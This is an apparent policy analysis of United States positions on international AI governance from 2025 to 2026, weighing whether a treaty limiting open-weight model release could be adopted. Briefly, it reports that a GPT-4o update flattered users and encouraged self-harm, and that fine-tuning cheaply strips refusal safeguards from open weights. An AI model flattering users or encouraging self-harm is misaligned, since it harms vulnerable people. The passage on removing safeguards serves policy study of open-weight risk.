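# The United States and binding international limits on AI, from the 2025 Paris summit to the question of a treaty on open weights

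## Open weights, limits on their release, and what makes an agreement binding

Since February 2025 the United States has declined or opposed most of the multilateral texts and bodies that other governments have proposed for artificial intelligence (AI). Over the same period it has encouraged American companies to publish AI models that anyone can download. Many researchers worry that the most capable of these models could help people make biological weapons or break into computer systems. One possible response is a treaty that limits which models a company may publish. It is hard to judge from these refusals alone whether a US administration could ever join such a treaty, because much of what the United States refused was not legally binding.

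### Model weights and irreversible release

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, billions of them in the larger models. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model only through a service. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. People often loosely call such models "open source". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI with the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that most of these releases leave out the training data and the training code.

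After launch, the developer of a closed model can limit harm by filtering inputs and outputs, checking who its customers are, watching for abuse and closing accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that a developer who publishes a model's weights loses all of these safeguards. Anyone running a downloaded copy can switch the filters off, and nobody else sees what they do with it.

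The publisher also cannot recall a model's weights once they are released. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A hosting site can make a model harder to find by taking it down, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on.

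Safeguards mostly don't hold reliably once someone else has a copy of the weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo that training by training the model further, which is called fine-tuning. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that fewer than 100 training examples can defeat some of the techniques meant to prevent this. Developers of newer defences often report that their models withstand thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked those defences, the best held for several hundred steps of further training. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

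Most users have neither the skill nor the wish to remove a model's safeguards, and the largest models need powerful hardware to run, let alone retrain. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But they note that one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, which ordinary users then only have to download.

The most promising defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with text about biological hazards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that filtering provided more than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after training. However, the filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook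 or scientific paper. Another team's attempt at filtering, on gpt-oss, did not work. It is also unclear how to filter out hacking, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

Open models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to the *Singapore Consensus*. So an ability that a closed developer restricts with filters this year may well be available next year in a model that anyone in any country can download.

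Publishing weights also has benefits. Outside researchers can inspect an open-weight model in ways they can't inspect a closed service. Hospitals and banks can run one without sending their data elsewhere, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt one for themselves. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk. The case for a limit concerns a small number of highly capable models. Nobody can recall a model once it is published, so any limit has to take effect before then.

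### Four kinds of release limit

The bluntest limit would ban companies from releasing the weights of any model above a capability threshold, which could be a measured level of ability or a proxy such as the computing power used in training. The threshold is hard to set. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower measured ability than a closed one, because it should be judged by what a well-equipped attacker could get out of it after fine-tuning. They add that the danger also depends on the country, since one with strong cyber defences and screening of DNA orders can withstand more capable models than one without. A treaty would still have to set one threshold for all its members. That threshold would also become outdated, because even a very capable model adds little risk if it does nothing beyond what people can already download.

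Under a licensing system, a developer applies to release a model's weights, and an authority decides case by case whether to approve the release, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. This handles unusual cases better than a fixed ban does, but it needs an authority with the staff to judge them, and it gives that authority a good deal of power over what companies may publish.

A delay only postpones the release of a model's weights. Z.AI voluntarily did something like this with GLM-5.3. Citing risks of misuse, the company first had vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access through a service, and published the full weights only once its safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. A legal rule would set a minimum delay or require a stage of restricted access before open release. Either way, the delay gives defenders time to prepare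 before the dangerous ability becomes widely available.

The mildest limit is a duty to test before release. It can stop a release only if a bad result has consequences, and its effect also depends heavily on what counts as a test. Testing a model as the developer ships it shows only the least that a misuser could do with it. To find out more, testers have to attack the safeguards, by fine-tuning and other means. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so before release. A treaty that required "testing" without specifying the kind could leave this practice unchanged.

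These forms are easy to combine. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones: full release for the safest, restricted or staged release for the middle group, and suspension for models that cross a red line. Their framework is voluntary and meant for developers, so it includes no state licence, but a government could write much the same scheme into law.

### Binding agreements and political commitments

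A binding agreement creates obligations under international law, whatever its title. A political commitment is a declaration or understanding in which governments state what they intend to do without legally obliging themselves to do it. A government that ignores one may annoy its partners, but it has not broken international law.

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, is a binding agreement. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The convention's articles state what each party "shall" do. Its final clauses set out how a state consents to be bound, how many must consent before the treaty takes effect, and how a party can leave, which takes a little over three months.

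The Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023, has none of these provisions. In the text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage". The declaration has no ratification clause, and it has no exit clause because it contains no binding commitments to withdraw from.

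*CoE Convention on AI* (Cooper, Young and Choi, 2024) explains that a state that signs the convention indicates that it intends to be bound, but is bound only once it has ratified the convention and the convention is in force.

A government can refuse a forum, a text or an obligation. It refuses a forum by staying away from a body or opposing its creation, a text by not putting its name to a document, and an obligation by declining to take on a legal duty. News coverage tends to conflate the three. A government that rejects a non-binding declaration has refused a text, but that doesn't show whether it would also refuse a treaty. A government can also attend every meeting and sign every document without taking on a legal duty.

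### The American record up to January 2025

Until 2025 the United States regularly took part in international AI governance, under presidents of both parties. Laura Caroli and Matt Mande review this record in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. During Donald Trump's first term, the United States endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, and welcomed similar non-binding principles from the G20. In 2020 it helped found the Global Partnership on AI. The Biden administration then added three larger items.

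The first was the Bletchley Declaration. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, backed it, as did the European Union. They wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They also gave the developers of such models a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. But they recognised that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and law. The declaration contains nothing about publishing weights. A smaller group, without China, also discussed testing by governments and companies together. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the United States among the participants, along with Meta and Mistral, two companies known for open-weight models.

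In March 2024 the United States went further and drafted a UN General Assembly resolution itself. The resolution called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and for narrowing the digital divide between and within countries. Introducing it, the American representative said the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) reported that China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it and that it was non-binding. It was again a political commitment, though the United States had promoted this one in a forum open to every state.

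The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The Council calls the convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

Parties to the convention must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must maintain measures on matters such as transparency, discrimination and privacy. It must give people a way to complain when an AI system violates their rights, and ensure that authorities or companies assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. It must also set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and report to a conference of the parties within two years. The conference can hold discussions and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties.

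The convention has wide exclusions. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use. A party must address the risks created by private companies, which publish most of the models at issue here, but it can choose between applying the convention's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the principles and Ukraine the other measures. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* cites Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who took this opt-in design to mean that the treaty is not especially binding. He is right that a party could do rather little about companies and still comply, but his conclusion goes a little too far, since parties must address the risks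 companies create and can choose only the method.

The convention does not limit the release of weights, though two clauses come close. One requires parties to mandate testing before a system's first use, but only "where appropriate", so a party could defend requiring tests before every open-weight release or before none. The other requires parties to assess whether certain uses of AI need a ban or moratorium, but publishing a model is not a use in that sense.

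The United States has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention but has not ratified it. The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, shows the American signature and no ratification or renunciation; it was last changed on 29 June 2026, when Albania's signature was added. Only the European Union has ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, before it binds anyone, including the EU. At least four more are therefore needed, and because the EU is not a member state, at least three of those must come from member states. American ratification would count towards the five but not towards the three.

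The Biden administration left behind two political commitments and a signature on a treaty that is still not in force. In February 2025 the new Trump administration declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which was also non-binding, and more refusals followed. Was Washington refusing to take part in forums, to endorse texts or to accept obligations?

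## The Paris summit declaration and Vice President Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance attended the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where he held talks with French President Emmanuel Macron and gave a speech. The United States refused to sign the summit's nonbinding closing declaration.

The Paris summit followed those at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. In CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli describes how the French hosts shifted the focus from safety to investment and the adoption of AI. Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people, while France and its co-host India received more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, which Caroli thinks made consensus much harder to reach.

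### What the declaration contained

The declaration's full title is "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". The website of the Prime Minister of Canada carries the whole text, which is short. The signatories set themselves six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", taking international frameworks into account
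- innovation, without market concentration
- good effects on work and labour markets
- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet"
- more international cooperation, to promote "coordination in international governance"

"Inclusive" in the declaration is largely about the gap between rich and poor countries. The signatories wanted to narrow inequalities and help developing countries build their own AI capacity. They mentioned gender equality and linguistic diversity only in a long list of matters for "global reflection" that also included consumer protection and intellectual property. "Sustainable" is mostly about energy. The signatories noted that a summit had discussed AI's energy use for the first time, and they welcomed an observatory on the subject with the International Energy Agency. They also announced a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories on AI and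 jobs.

The signatories referred to existing international frameworks, acknowledging work by the UN General Assembly, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. The United States had taken part in much of this work. The signatories also reaffirmed a commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both from the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN text of 2024.

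Semafor's headline *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) is misleading, because the declaration says very little about safety. One paragraph commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits, notes the voluntary commitments launched there and promises to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. When a draft leaked before the summit, a critic quoted in Transformer's *Leaked* called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". The final text is hardly better in that respect. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged governments not to sign because it found the declaration vague and unambitious.

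Like the Bletchley Declaration, the Paris declaration is a political commitment, and EU governments treated it as one. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), which records their unanimous endorsement, labels the item "Approval of an NBI", or non-binding instrument.

The declaration does not restrict the release of model weights. The signatories mentioned open models only once, and favorably, when they spoke of solutions "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". They did not define an open model, and the phrase leaves each country to apply its own law, so it does not protect open release. Still, a government that wanted its companies to publish weights had no reason to refuse the declaration over its treatment of open models.

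The Canadian copy of the declaration lists 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Other counts differ by one or two, perhaps because the French presidency let more countries join after the event. China, India, France, Germany, Japan, Canada, Brazil and South Korea all signed, and the United States and Britain were the only G7 members that did not. China's signature surprised observers, according to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025). Some other governments that had backed the Bletchley Declaration, including Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Turkey, are also missing from the list, but their absence attracted almost no attention.

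### The American refusal

The United States gave no official reason at the time for not signing the declaration. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that it did not immediately explain its decision, and the Law Gazette reported that it declined to give its reasons. The known accounts of its objections come from other people.

The most direct account comes from an official of a signatory country who was present for the talks over the text. The official said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off, according to a Financial Times report reposted as Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. Caroli writes that the Americans also reportedly objected to the passages on inclusivity, diversity and the environment. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, cites a report in The Times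 that the United States had stipulated that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

The published text fits the report in The Times fairly well. It doesn't refer to existential risk, but it mentions the United Nations several times and discusses AI's energy use at some length. If the report was right, the United States got one of its demands and then refused to sign a document that ignored the others. This is still a reconstruction from anonymous accounts, none of which suggests that the Americans thought the declaration would create legal duties.

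*World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that there were three policy statements at the summit, the main declaration and separate ones on labour and military AI, and that neither the United States nor Britain signed any of them. The military statement called for restrictions on fully autonomous weapons, a much more substantive matter than anything in the main declaration. The refusal was therefore broader than most coverage suggested, although it was still only a refusal to sign statements.

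### The British refusal

Britain explained its refusal to sign by saying that the declaration did too little. A government spokesperson said that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, gave the same reasons five months later in a letter answering a question from the House of Lords. She wrote that Britain had agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity, and that British AI legislation would have to fit within a broader global approach to AI security.

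Not everyone believed this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. A person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", nearly the opposite of the official line. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* attributes the refusal partly to strategic alignment with Washington. A Downing Street spokesman denied any such connection, saying "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025).

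Britain may well have had both motives. But it signed the summit's agreement on sustainability, so it evidently did not share the objection to environmental language that people attributed to the Americans. A government can decline to sign a declaration because the text goes too far or because it does not go far enough, and the missing signature alone does not show which.

### Vance's speech

Washington gave no reasons for declining to sign the declaration, so many reporters looked for them in Vance's speech. Hallam, for example, explains the decision by listing what Vance said. The full transcript, in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), gives only limited support for doing this. Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes and never mentioned the declaration, the United Nations, treaties or open-weight models. The speech is good evidence of the administration's general view of AI regulation, but it does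 not explain the decision.

Vance began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Later he said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and that power plants and chip factories would matter more. Near the end he softened this, saying that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", "but focus matters". That is a claim about priorities that leaves room for some safety rules, though he didn't name one he would accept.

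Vance closed with a story about holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones, and that holding back on AI would endanger what Lafayette and the American founders had begun. The comparison fits closed models better than open ones, because a company that publishes a model's weights cannot control who gets them.

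Vance argued that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry "just as it's taking off". He said the EU's Digital Services Act, which deals with online content, had created massive regulations on taking down posts and policing misinformation. He also said the cost of complying with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, had led some smaller firms to block European users. He didn't mention the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI directly. Other governments, he said, were reportedly thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and America would not accept it.

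Vance introduced these laws as "onerous international rules", but they are EU laws rather than international agreements. The EU passed them without asking the United States, and American firms must obey them if they want European customers. A treaty would bind the United States only with its consent. Someone who objects to the Digital Services Act could still object to a treaty as too burdensome, but not on the grounds that foreigners had imposed it.

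Vance was also suspicious of large companies that ask for rules. He argued that the loudest demands for regulation very often come from firms that already have an advantage in the market, and that politicians should ask whether a proposed safety rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. He promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech" and everyone else. His argument about incumbents is probably the part of the speech that matters most for open weights, because a limit on release would restrict companies that publish their models but not those that sell access to closed ones, though Vance did not make that connection himself. His position on market power was close to that of the declaration, whose signatories also wanted to avoid concentration.

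Vance recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He said the administration would ensure that American AI systems were free from ideological bias and never restricted citizens' free speech, and would not let anyone turn them into tools of "authoritarian censorship". He applied the same argument to Europe, saying that protecting a child from a predator online was very different from stopping adults from reading opinions that a government considers misinformation. His complaint was about control over what people can read and what AI systems produce, so it has less bearing on a rule that would stop a company from publishing a model because the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

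Vance then warned other countries against technology deals with authoritarian states. He said some regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda. He also warned about their cheap, subsidised exports, such as security cameras and 5G equipment, and said that partnering with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China. The Chinese company DeepSeek had made its new reasoning model freely available the month before, and Hallam notes that the news contributed to a 17 percent fall in the share price of the American chipmaker Nvidia.

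In the same passage Vance promised to work with allies to protect AI and chip technology and to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities". He therefore favoured coordinated international restrictions on access to powerful AI, provided they applied to adversaries. He did not mention that adversaries can also attain AI capabilities by downloading published weights.

Early in the speech, Vance also said that the United States did not want to go it alone, and that trust between countries required "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it. It isn't clear whether he meant rules agreed between countries or only lighter national laws in many countries, and his next sentence, an appeal to Europeans to be more optimistic, doesn't clarify this. Either way, he was asking for rules of a certain kind, which does not imply that he rejected all rules. Nover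 (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, wrote that Vance placed innovation above international accords, but Vance did not discuss any accord. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a sympathetic account by a free-market think tank, is closer to the transcript in calling the speech a rejection of European-style regulation.

European leaders at the summit also favored less regulation. Macron said he wanted to cut red tape, though he insisted that people would not trust AI without some regulation. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also promised to cut red tape. The headline of *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025), a report that Fortune carried, presents her words on the subject as Vance's.

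### Was Paris a rejection of binding governance?

Nobody at the Paris summit offered the United States a binding rule on AI, so the common claim that it rejected binding international governance there is wrong if taken literally.

Most of the reported American objections to the statement were to particular subjects, such as diversity and the environment, which a treaty on dangerous models could leave out. It is reasonable to guess that a government unwilling to sign even a mild, non-binding statement would refuse a treaty, but this assumes that the Americans were objecting to commitment itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly argues that a separate process confined to the security risks of the most advanced models would threaten Vance's vision less, because it would not need broad regulation across society.

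The reported dislike of multilateral language is harder for a treaty on weight release to avoid, because any such treaty would need countries to coordinate. This is the best evidence from Paris for a wider refusal, but it rests mainly on what one unnamed official from another government told a newspaper.

A year later the same administration signed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi, which was also non-binding. The government technology outlet MeriTalk reports that this text also acknowledged AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, so that subject alone evidently did not stop the United States from signing. In his speech there, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said that Vance had tried in Paris to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity. But Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* records that Kratsios also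 declared that the United States totally rejects global governance, a phrase Vance had not used in Paris. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists that rejection among the themes of Kratsios's remarks.

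## The United Nations, later summits and the rejection of "global governance"

After the Paris summit, American officials came to use "global governance of AI" for what they reject, meaning rules, standards or oversight from international bodies. They have often used the phrase to criticize the United Nations. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies, neither of which can bind states.

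### Two bodies without power over states

Governments first agreed to create the two bodies in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) settled the details and excluded military uses of AI from both bodies' work.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments. The UN Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees may not serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs*, India's ambassador to the UN, Parvathaneni (2026), names the co-chairs as Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer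 scientist who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*.

The Panel's members review existing research on the benefits and harms of AI. They publish one summary report a year, and shorter briefs on single topics when they see a need. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members can describe dangers but cannot tell governments how to respond. The resolution gives them no power to demand data from a company, test a model or inspect a laboratory.

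The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of at most two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments meet with companies, researchers and other interested groups to compare approaches and discuss cooperation. The topics listed in the resolution include safe systems, human oversight, human rights and the shortage of computing power in poor countries. The resolution also lists the development of open-source software and open AI models, without suggesting any restrictions on them.

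Two co-chairs write a summary of each Dialogue. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting will also consult governments to seek "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These consultations are the closest the resolution comes to a negotiation, and their results would only feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the two bodies continue in their present form.

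Governments can ignore the Panel's report and the co-chairs' summary without breaking any rule. The founding resolution does not bind them either, because the General Assembly can generally only make recommendations, except on the UN's own budget and internal affairs.

The UN General Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, although the United States could have forced one. At the same meeting, the American delegate called for a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. On that text, 114 countries voted in favour and only the United States voted against.

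So the delegation was willing to stand alone that morning. The AI resolution would have passed anyway, and perhaps the Americans didn't think it was worth fighting. Still, they let both forums be created, and less than six months later they called them an overreach.

### The Action Plan and the Security Council speech

The administration had set out its complaints about international AI work a month before the resolution, in the third pillar of its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which covers diplomacy and security. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* quotes the main passage, in which the administration supports "likeminded nations working together" on AI but complains that too many of these efforts have called for burdensome regulation or for vague codes of conduct that promote un-American "cultural agendas". The administration also says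 that Chinese companies have influenced other efforts in an attempt to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

Nextgov interprets the plan as opposing any AI framework from an international body. The quoted passage is narrower because its wording is "too many" rather than all. A treaty on model weights could avoid the complaint about cultural agendas as easily as it could avoid most of the reported Paris objections. But it would regulate companies and achieve little without China, so negotiators would immediately face the other two complaints, about regulation and China.

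The administration accepted that countries might share rules, but it wanted other governments to converge on its own approach and to do so by buying American products. CSIS points to an executive order on AI exports from the same month, whose stated aim is for the world to adopt American technologies, standards and governance models.

Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). The Global Dialogue held its launch meeting in New York the same week.

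In the rest of the speech, in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Kratsios contrasted "bureaucratic management" with the freedom of citizens, the independence of nations and "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen". He said that broad over-regulation leads to centralisation and makes it more likely that AI will be used for tyranny and conquest. He called social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" ideological fixations that hinder progress. But he accepted that improper use of AI could erode deterrence and be destabilising, and said "dealmaking and diplomacy" could produce both prosperity and security.

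Kratsios objected to control by international institutions but spoke warmly of agreements between governments. He did not mention treaties or the release of model weights. His speech does not rule out a treaty that each country enforced on its own companies, because such a treaty would give no institution centralised control, though an administration with these views is unlikely to seek one. Axios went further, warning that the United States might not be part of any global agreement on dealing with AI disasters. That forecast may prove right, but Kratsios did not say it himself.

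Kratsios's complaint applied more to the other speeches at the meeting, some of which called for binding rules, than to the two new bodies. Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and for a legally binding ban, by 2026, on lethal weapons that operate without human control. Panama's foreign minister wanted an international regulatory framework for developing and deploying AI. Like the United States, Russia had doubts about the venue, and its delegate found it hard to see how such a general topic fell within the Security Council's mandate.

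### The vote on the Panel's members

The United States most clearly refused a forum on 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel and had reservations only about the expert Russia had nominated. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

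Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". The American delegation strongly objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called both the Panel and the Dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. It urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" advanced technologies.

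This misdescribes the Panel, whose forty scientists and other experts may only summarise research and cannot dictate or regulate anything. The statement suggests that the US delegation did not want the UN doing this work at all. The words "as currently constituted" might mean that the delegation would have accepted a different panel, but it did not describe one.

The American objection makes more sense as a worry about what the Panel might lead to. Several of the Panel's supporters clearly hoped for more than an annual report. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries, recalled their demand for "comprehensive international frameworks". Spain's delegate said that AI required "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". A government that expects a scientific body to become the first step towards rules may prefer to oppose it early. But any such rules would need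 a separate agreement, which the United States could decline to join. Its vote in February 2026 shows how it views UN involvement, but little about which duties it would accept elsewhere.

The administration has also withdrawn from several other international organisations and cut funding for others, so some of this hostility was to the UN in general and had little to do with AI. Even its hostility to the UN was not consistent. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the unit that inspects the UN's agencies, and nobody asked for a vote.

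### New Delhi: a total rejection and a signature

Eight days after the vote, Kratsios addressed the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi as head of the American delegation. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, adding that the administration had said so many times. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) noted that the leaders at the summit were expected to issue a statement after he spoke. Readers that day would probably have expected the United States to decline to sign it, as it had declined to sign the Paris statement.

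Instead, the United States signed the declaration, which does not fit well with the argument of the speech. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) gave the Global Dialogue as an example of the many international forums with a "general atmosphere of fear". He told other governments that putting their own people first did not mean joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Taken literally, that description covers nearly every international agreement, since a critic can call any political commitment symbolic and any treaty a sacrifice. The United States signed anyway, so "totally reject" is a poor guide to what this administration will do when offered a tolerable text.

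The signature shows that Washington was not refusing on principle to endorse AI texts alongside other countries. It is weaker evidence of Washington's position on obligations, since the declaration, like the one in Paris, created none.

Kratsios argued that AI governance should be "local" rather than global, because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He accepted that people would not trust AI without policies to protect them, including regulation, and he favoured rules for specific sectors and uses. He also offered foreign governments help in buying American AI. The offer included finance from several US agencies and a new World Bank fund, a programme to bring partner countries' own companies into American systems, and a branch of the Peace Corps, the American volunteer service, to help poorer countries use AI. He also announced an initiative on industry-led standards for AI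 agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Kratsios said that American companies and open-source models would let countries train and fine-tune AI for their own languages and cultures while keeping the data inside their borders. Open models were thus part of what the United States offered as an alternative to global governance, and a treaty that stopped American companies from publishing their best ones would make that offer less attractive.

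### What the State Department would coordinate on

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, gave a less sweeping account in June 2026 at an event of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He also said officials were discussing the possible benefits of working with other countries on cybersecurity threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, which he called "real-world harms". According to Nextgov, he said the administration had not yet decided how far to go.

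Helberg's distinction is more useful than the slogan. A supranational body, in the usual sense, can bind members that disagree with its decisions, as the EU can. The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue have no such power, and an ordinary treaty, under which governments agree on a rule and each applies it at home, doesn't create one. An international authority that licensed models, or that could overrule a national decision to release one, would be much closer to what he described.

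Helberg's list of harms offers some encouragement to anyone who wants a limit on open weights, because it includes hacking, but he did not mention biological weapons among his examples. "Coordinating" could also mean as little as exchanging warnings about attacks. He was describing an unfinished discussion inside the government, which is fairly weak evidence for predicting either a treaty or a refusal.

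His remarks came as the administration was shifting its domestic policy slightly. That same week, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily let the government examine models for cybersecurity and national security risks before release.

### Geneva, the G20 and Trump's speech to the General Assembly

The Global Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A Brookings briefing guide (2026) describes the UN as having convened all 193 member states, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, with more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. About 30 countries therefore sent no delegation, and the total doesn't show whether the United States was among them. Knowing whether it attended would add little to our understanding of the US position, since Washington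 had already attacked the Dialogue in both New York and New Delhi.

The meeting gave little support to the American view that a regulator was emerging. Its outcome was a summary by the co-chairs. CADE does not list a limit on publishing weights among the summary's recurring themes, which it identifies as the gap between rich and poor countries, computing infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation.

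By September the United States had gone from keeping its distance from such bodies to discouraging new ones. It held the 2026 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, with a leaders' summit due in Miami in December. On 1 September it hosted commerce ministers and technology executives in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026) reports that the Americans pressed the other members to avoid creating new rules for AI. A White House official said that Washington would also ask them not to set up new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). The administration was divided over its own AI policy at the time, according to *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026).

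In Chapel Hill the United States tried to stop any new bodies or rules from being created by asking other countries to refrain. This went further than declining to join, which would have left the others free to proceed without it. If the United States kept this up, countries that wanted to write a treaty on weights first and invite it to join later would have to do so against American opposition.

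Trump addressed the General Assembly three weeks later, on 22 September 2026, less than an hour after Guterres spoke. The Secretary-General said that countries leading in AI must share information about emerging safety risks, and he proposed a multilateral framework for managing them, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also called for the "responsible pacing of AI".

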